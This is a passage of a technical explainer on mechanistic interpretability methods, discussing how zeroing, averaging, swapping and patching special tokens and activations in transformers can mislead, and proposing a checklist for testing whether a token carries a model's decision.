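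Parodi and colleagues infer that registers protect the patches from depending on [CLS]. The contrast is too large to be chance, but its size on segmentation is unclear. Their supplement lists a difference of 10.7 points for the significance test, while the difference calculated from the scores above is about 36. The test may have used a different measure, such as the share of correctly labelled patches. Registers may also not be the only cause, because the models come from separate training runs and DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in patch size and training method.

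A more serious problem is that this part of the study relies on zeros alone. The researchers report results with averaged [CLS] vectors for classification, but not for segmentation or correspondence. In their own tests on DINOv3, zeroing the registers lowered the segmentation score by 30.9 points, while replacing them with averages did not lower it. The 37.1-point drop could likewise occur because the patches in a model without registers depend on having a typical vector at [CLS], whichever image it comes from.

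Repeating the segmentation test with an averaged [CLS] would largely settle what the patches need from the token. If the score returned to about 70%, they would need only its presence. If it stayed near 34%, they would be using information about the image from [CLS], which would then be acting as the kind of relay Tong and colleagues proposed. Vilas and colleagues' blocking experiment gives some reason to expect the score to recover, because patches in their ViT-B/32 lost no class information when they could not attend to [CLS]. But that model learned from labelled images, and identifying the class is a different task from labelling each patch.

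### Averaging a contribution instead of a token

"Mean-ablating the class token" can also refer to an intervention that costs about one point of accuracy instead of all of it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied CLIP image encoders, which take their output from a class token. They split the final vector at this position into its attention and MLP terms:

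$$c_L = c_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{attention}_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Part of each attention term comes from the class token attending to itself. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced this part, in every layer and head, with its average over ImageNet's validation images, leaving every other term in the sum unchanged. In separate tests, they replaced all the MLP terms with their averages, either alone or together with the class token's self-attention part, and measured how often the encoder still picked the right ImageNet class.

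| Encoder | Unaltered (%) | Class token's own contribution averaged (%) | MLPs averaged (%) | Both averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 69.37 | 67.04 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.38 | 74.12 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.89 | 76.30 | 76.29 |

Replacing the class token's own contribution with its average lowered accuracy by about one point in each encoder. When the MLP terms had already been averaged, averaging this contribution too made almost no further difference, and accuracy rose slightly in the smallest encoder. Gandelsman and colleagues also averaged the attention terms from the first layer upwards, and accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers. The image-specific part of the output therefore comes almost entirely from information that attention moves from the patches to the class token in those four layers.

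Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that this result concerns only direct effects. They changed terms in the final sum after the network had computed all of them, so no layer ran on an altered vector. Overwriting the class token in a middle layer would also have indirect effects, for instance by changing its queries and therefore how much it attends to each patch.

To see how much the two measurements can differ, suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by 8 units, with 0.5 coming from the class token's own contribution, 6 from the patches and 1.5 from the MLPs. Averaging the token's own contribution might reduce 0.5 to 0.1, leaving a lead of 7.6. If an experimenter instead overwrites the whole class token with its average just before the last four layers, its queries no longer suit the image. It then attends to less relevant patches, which supply 3 units instead of 6. The lead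 falls to 5 or less, even though the token's direct contribution was small.

Averaging a contribution can't disturb later computation, so the one-point loss doesn't come from an unusual internal state. But averaging can't show whether the class token's earlier content affects what it later attends to. Testing that requires changing the token while the network runs, and the replacement itself may cause some of the loss in performance.

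## How interventions mislead, and the checks that catch it

Interventions on special tokens can produce false positives, where the network appears to depend on a token's content but does not, and false negatives, where it does depend on the content but the experiment shows no effect. Most known false positives come from off-distribution states, which are easiest to create by overwriting a token with zeros.

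### How a zeroed token disturbs attention

Most transformers normalise the vector at each position before they compute attention. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

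The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If every entry of $x$ is zero, the fraction is zero and only $\beta$ remains. The token's key is then $W_K\beta$ for every input, which may not resemble any key the token has in an ordinary run. Many language models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which has no $\beta$. In these models, a zeroed token usually has a key of zeros, so its attention score is 0 for every query.

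Suppose that a head normally gives a special token a score of 4 and each of three patches a score of 1. The special token's weight is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 3e^1} = \frac{54.6}{62.8} \approx 0.87$$

If zeroing the token lowers its score to 0, its weight falls to $1/(1 + 8.15) \approx 0.11$ and the patches receive the rest. To show the effect on the head's output, we can treat each value vector as a single number, 0 for the special token and 2 for each patch.

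| State of the special token | Its score | Its weight | Weight on each patch | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Zeroed | 0 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.78 |

The output grows almost sevenfold, although the special token had contributed nothing to it. An average vector that kept the score near 4 would have left the output near 0.26. The oversized output then enters the residual stream, so the next layer computes its queries and keys from unusual vectors. This fits the register experiments of Parodi and colleagues, in which substituting zeros disturbed attention increasingly through the network, while substituting averages barely disturbed it.

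Zeroing a token can also increase the attention it attracts, because 0 is not a neutral score. This may happen when the other tokens have negative scores.

### Very large activations

Zeroing only a few numbers in a token's vector can have a similar effect. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of numbers in these models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produces about 40,000 numbers at a given layer, and at most four are this large. The largest averages about 2,557, while a typical number is around 0.2 in size. The large numbers always appear in the same two components of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline.

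Sun and colleagues set these few numbers to zero at the layer where they first appear, then let the model continue as usual. In a separate test, they set each number to its average over 100 texts. They measured accuracy on five sets of questions, and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

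| Large activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. The model needs the massive activations, but they hold almost nothing about the particular text. Sun and colleagues describe them as biases, meaning constants that the model adds to its computation. They draw most of the attention to their tokens, which then supply nearly the same vector to every position. An experimenter who only zeroed them might wrongly conclude that these tokens store something vital about the text, while one who only replaced them with their averages might wrongly conclude that the activations are useless.

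Normalisation helps explain why zeroing a few numbers can have such a large effect. In an invented example, a vector has 4,096 numbers, one of them 2,500 and the rest 0.2 in size. RMSNorm divides them by their root mean square, which is about 39, so the small numbers shrink to 0.005. If an experimenter zeroes the large number first, the root mean square is 0.2 and the small numbers become 1, about 200 times as large as they would otherwise be after normalisation. The token's key and value then depend on thousands of numbers that normally have almost no influence.

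Sun and colleagues found the same contrast between substituting zeros and substituting averages in a CLIP image encoder. Two years before Parodi and colleagues, they also replaced all the registers in DINOv2 with averages at every layer, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points across four model sizes.

However, zeroing does not always damage a model. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more language models, this time with the special start token that most of them expect. On Wikipedia text, zeroing raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 7.26 to 18,441 and that of Falcon-7B from 10.89 to 109.65, but that of Phi-4 only from 6.08 to 6.23. Replacing the activations with their averages left perplexity unchanged in all three. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would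 damage, so a harmless result in one model is no reason to trust zeroing in another.

### Averages and swaps that do not fit

Averaging worked in these experiments because the large activations hardly vary between texts. But a [CLS] vector late in a classifier varies widely, so its average may not resemble any real vector. If a model has 1,000 equally common classes whose [CLS] vectors are each 10 units long and at right angles to one another, their average is only $10/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.32$ units long. Normalisation then scales it up to the usual length, so the next layer receives a full-strength blend of all 1,000 classes.

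A swap inserts a real vector, but swapping only part of a state can produce a combination that never occurs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their example, a network's vectors have two components and always lie within 5 units of some centre. Measured from that centre, one input gives (5, 0) and another gives (0, 5). Copying the first component of the first vector into the second gives (5, 5), which is 7.07 units from the centre and outside the region of real vectors. The paper also extends the proof to every other shape except boxes aligned with the components, which are the only shapes where each component can take any of its values regardless of the others.

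For the same reason, a whole token from another image may not fit its new context. The [CLS] vector and the patch vectors are parts of one state and do not vary independently.

An intervention can move an activation outside its usual region without causing a problem. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and the unusual part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so that layer's output does not change. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network does not use on real inputs, and they stress that the harm depends on what the experimenter wants to claim.

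Corrupting a prompt with noise is riskier than swapping one of its words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" either by changing it to "Mary" or by adding strong noise to its embedding. On uncorrupted prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the last position give the correct name 0.58 of their attention. When the name was swapped, these heads attended in much the same way to "John", which was now the correct answer. When noise was added, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

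Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of an earlier group of heads that controls which name the copying heads avoid. This recovered the whole logit difference when they had changed the name, but only about half of it when they had added noise. The noise had evidently disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove. They call this evidence tentative, but it supports their recommendation to use matched inputs wherever possible.

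### Fitting the replacement

Optimal ablation, the method of Li and Janson that replaces a component with the least damaging constant, avoids having to guess which value is neutral. If $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary output and $M(x; a)$ its output with the constant $a$ in place of the component, the method looks for

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two outputs differ. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed.

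One test compared several kinds of ablation with swaps between closely matched prompts, which disturb the context less. Ablation with the optimal constant ranked GPT-2's components most similarly to the swaps, with a rank correlation of 0.907. Averages and random resampling both gave about 0.83, and zeros gave 0.590. Besides exaggerating damage, zeros therefore give a poorer picture of which components matter most.

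An experimenter could replace a special token's vector at a middle layer with one constant vector, fitted to keep the model's output accurate, and then test the model on new inputs. If accuracy held, the model would not need the token's content after that layer. A drop in accuracy would probably come mostly, but not necessarily entirely, from the missing information. Li and Janson point out that even the best constant may give later layers misleading information. It may also lie far from any real vector, since it is fitted only to produce a good output.

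### Right answers by the wrong route

An intervention can also produce exactly the predicted answer through a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

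The first unit has no effect on the output, the second could affect it but is 0 for every real input, and the third carries the signal.

For an input of 1 the units hold (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they hold (5, 0, 5). If we copy only the sum $h_1 + h_2$ from the second run into the first, the sum becomes 5, while the difference $h_1 - h_2$ and the third unit both stay at 1. The units then hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the second run, but only because the patch made the second unit nonzero, while the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still holds 1.

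Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 with the sentences about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping vectors along it changes the answer as desired. Swapping along one such direction in a single layer's MLP reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, while swapping the MLP's whole activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream passed a comparable test, because its reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% reverses the model's average preference between the names.

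Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the removal test also rejects correct explanations. They apply it to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Once they remove the part of that unit's direction that does not affect the output, a swap from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

That result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' procedure restores it to length 1, and the swap then gives 5. However, the same test on their misleading direction also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and it is all that remains after the removal. The copying network illustrates the illusion well, but it is too small to show whether the removal test can detect it.

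Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about GPT-2. The supposedly illusory directions changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with around 85% in their own studies of other models, so they think the search failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection. They argue that a component which consistently moves the logit difference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer, because three such components together would change it.

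The two groups also disagree about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard these effects as real facts about representations spread over many units. Makelov and colleagues concede that a change of coordinates in the copying network would make the misleading direction look like the correct one. But in GPT-2, such a change would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. The objection that these effects are illusions is therefore strongest against claims that one particular component holds the information.

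Swapping a whole [CLS] vector avoids this problem because every part of the vector comes from the same run, but searching for a "decision direction" within the vector does not avoid it. If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole vector, that is a warning sign, though it could also mean that different parts of the vector normally cancel each other out.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted extra routes in four language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure the routes stayed inactive on every ordinary prompt tested. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions, at the subject of a sentence or at its last token. Switching the planted routes off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

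One way to check for misleading successes is to measure how far the altered vector lies from ordinary ones. On a pronoun task, this check did worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The misleading successes tended to lie closer to ordinary vectors than the genuine successes did.

A check later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping neurons in later MLPs within their ranges from ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. In the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. Adding a check on combinations helped in most of these cases.

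The problem seems rare in models without planted routes. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen trained a direction at its last token and barred it from the directions most likely to carry the answer, and about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement then relied on out-of-range neurons. Few researchers would run so artificial a search, but it shows that the problem can occur at the last position, where decoder models produce their answers.

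### Spare copies and compensation

False negatives have a simpler cause. If a decision exists in two places, removing one copy may change nothing.

Suppose that after layer 8 an image classifier stores its decision both at [CLS] and in a group of patches. Other evidence shifts the logit difference 2 units towards the wrong answer. In one version of this network, each copy of the decision shifts it 4 units towards the right answer. In another, the [CLS] copy shifts it 8 units towards the right answer, and the patches do the same only if the [CLS] copy is missing.

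| Copy overwritten | Logit difference, copies add up | Logit difference, patches as backup |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +6 | +6 |
| [CLS] | +2 | +6 |
| Patches | +2 | +6 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

Suppose one network adds together two copies of its decision, and another uses the second copy only as a backup. Overwriting one copy at a time causes no wrong answers in either network. In the first network, it does change the logit difference, which reveals that each copy contributes. In the second, the logit difference stays the same until the experimenter overwrites both copies.

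Real language models behave somewhat like the second network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. At the last position, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer with how much that logit fell after the replacement.

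When a layer's output is replaced, the preferred answer's logit should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the replacement can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less. In the main examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after an earlier one was disabled. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss, so replacing the output of a layer that contributed 10 units would lower the logit by only about 3.

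Some researchers suspected that models learn to compensate for a disrupted layer because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But this model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. The experiments replaced the outputs of single layers, not the whole residual stream, so they do not show how much of a missing [CLS] or EOS vector later layers could restore.

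Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven language model families, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's addition, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed to match. Removing a layer therefore also removes the next layer's correction, so the layer's apparent importance can be smaller than its direct contribution even without a backup.

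This correction may affect some special tokens more than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, no layers showed a clear correction at the start token, while an average of about 12 did at newline tokens. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2 or the Phi models, and they cite work on vision transformers in which layers tend to reinforce one another instead. The results are therefore more relevant to EOS tokens in recent language models than to [CLS] in image classifiers.

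### Measures that hide a change

The choice of measure can also produce a false negative. Accuracy changes only when the answer flips, as in the network whose copies add up. Probability varies continuously, but it cannot fall below 0, so it can miss a component that works against the right answer.

Activation patching can miss a component that lowers the correct answer's score if the effect is measured by probability, which cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2, where one head in the last layer is known to lower the score of the correct name. In the run with the changed name, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so restoring this head could lower it by at most 0.03. It fell by 0.022, just short of the roughly 0.027 they required to count a head as important. They did detect the head when they measured the logit difference, which has no such limit.

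The choice of measure can even change where an effect seems to be. Zhang and Nanda traced facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL. They found that the last token of the subject had 4.33 times as much effect as its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. A study that used probability alone could easily have concluded that nearly all of the effect came from a single position.

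### A protocol for testing a special token

These errors need different checks, so no single experiment can establish that a token carries a decision. The following sequence of checks would catch most of the errors.

1. **Choose matched inputs.** Use pairs of equal length that differ in the property of interest and clearly differ in output before any intervention. Otherwise a swap may have nothing to transfer, which probably explains the null result of Bianco and Shiller. Try several kinds of pair, because Zhang and Nanda found different heads when they changed different names in the same sentence.
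2. **Check the two ends of the network.** In a model that reads its answer only from [CLS], the architecture fixes the result of swapping this token before the first layer and after the last. Any other result points to a mistake in the code.
3. **Swap in both directions at every layer.** A successful swap in one direction can hide the fact that other positions would have been enough by themselves. Record the logit difference to catch changes too small to flip the answer, and the separate logits to distinguish transfer from general damage.
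4. **Swap between inputs with the same answer.** A [CLS] vector from another picture of a dog should leave the answer "dog" in place. If accuracy falls, the mismatch between the token and its context is doing harm, and some of the effect in the previous step may have the same cause.
5. **Compare several replacements.** Overwrite the token with its average and with values from other inputs, and fit an optimal constant if the two disagree. Use zeros only for comparison, since they can exaggerate how much the network needs the token's content.
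6. **Overwrite other positions as a control.** Choose positions that normally receive about as much attention as the special token. This catches damage that would follow from disturbing any position the network attends to heavily.
7. **Inspect the later layers.** Compare attention weights and vector lengths with those in ordinary runs. Then hold later neurons within their usual ranges and see whether the effect survives. If it disappears, the intervention may have produced the right answer by an unusual route.
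8. **Follow up small effects with joint interventions.** Overwrite the token together with any suspected copies, and stop it from reading the input again in later layers. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate ones suggests redundancy or compensation. Use the same range of replacements as before, since overwriting more positions also creates more opportunities for damage.
9. **Repeat on new inputs and another training run.** This catches results that depend on the examples used to choose a layer or direction, or on the peculiarities of one set of weights.
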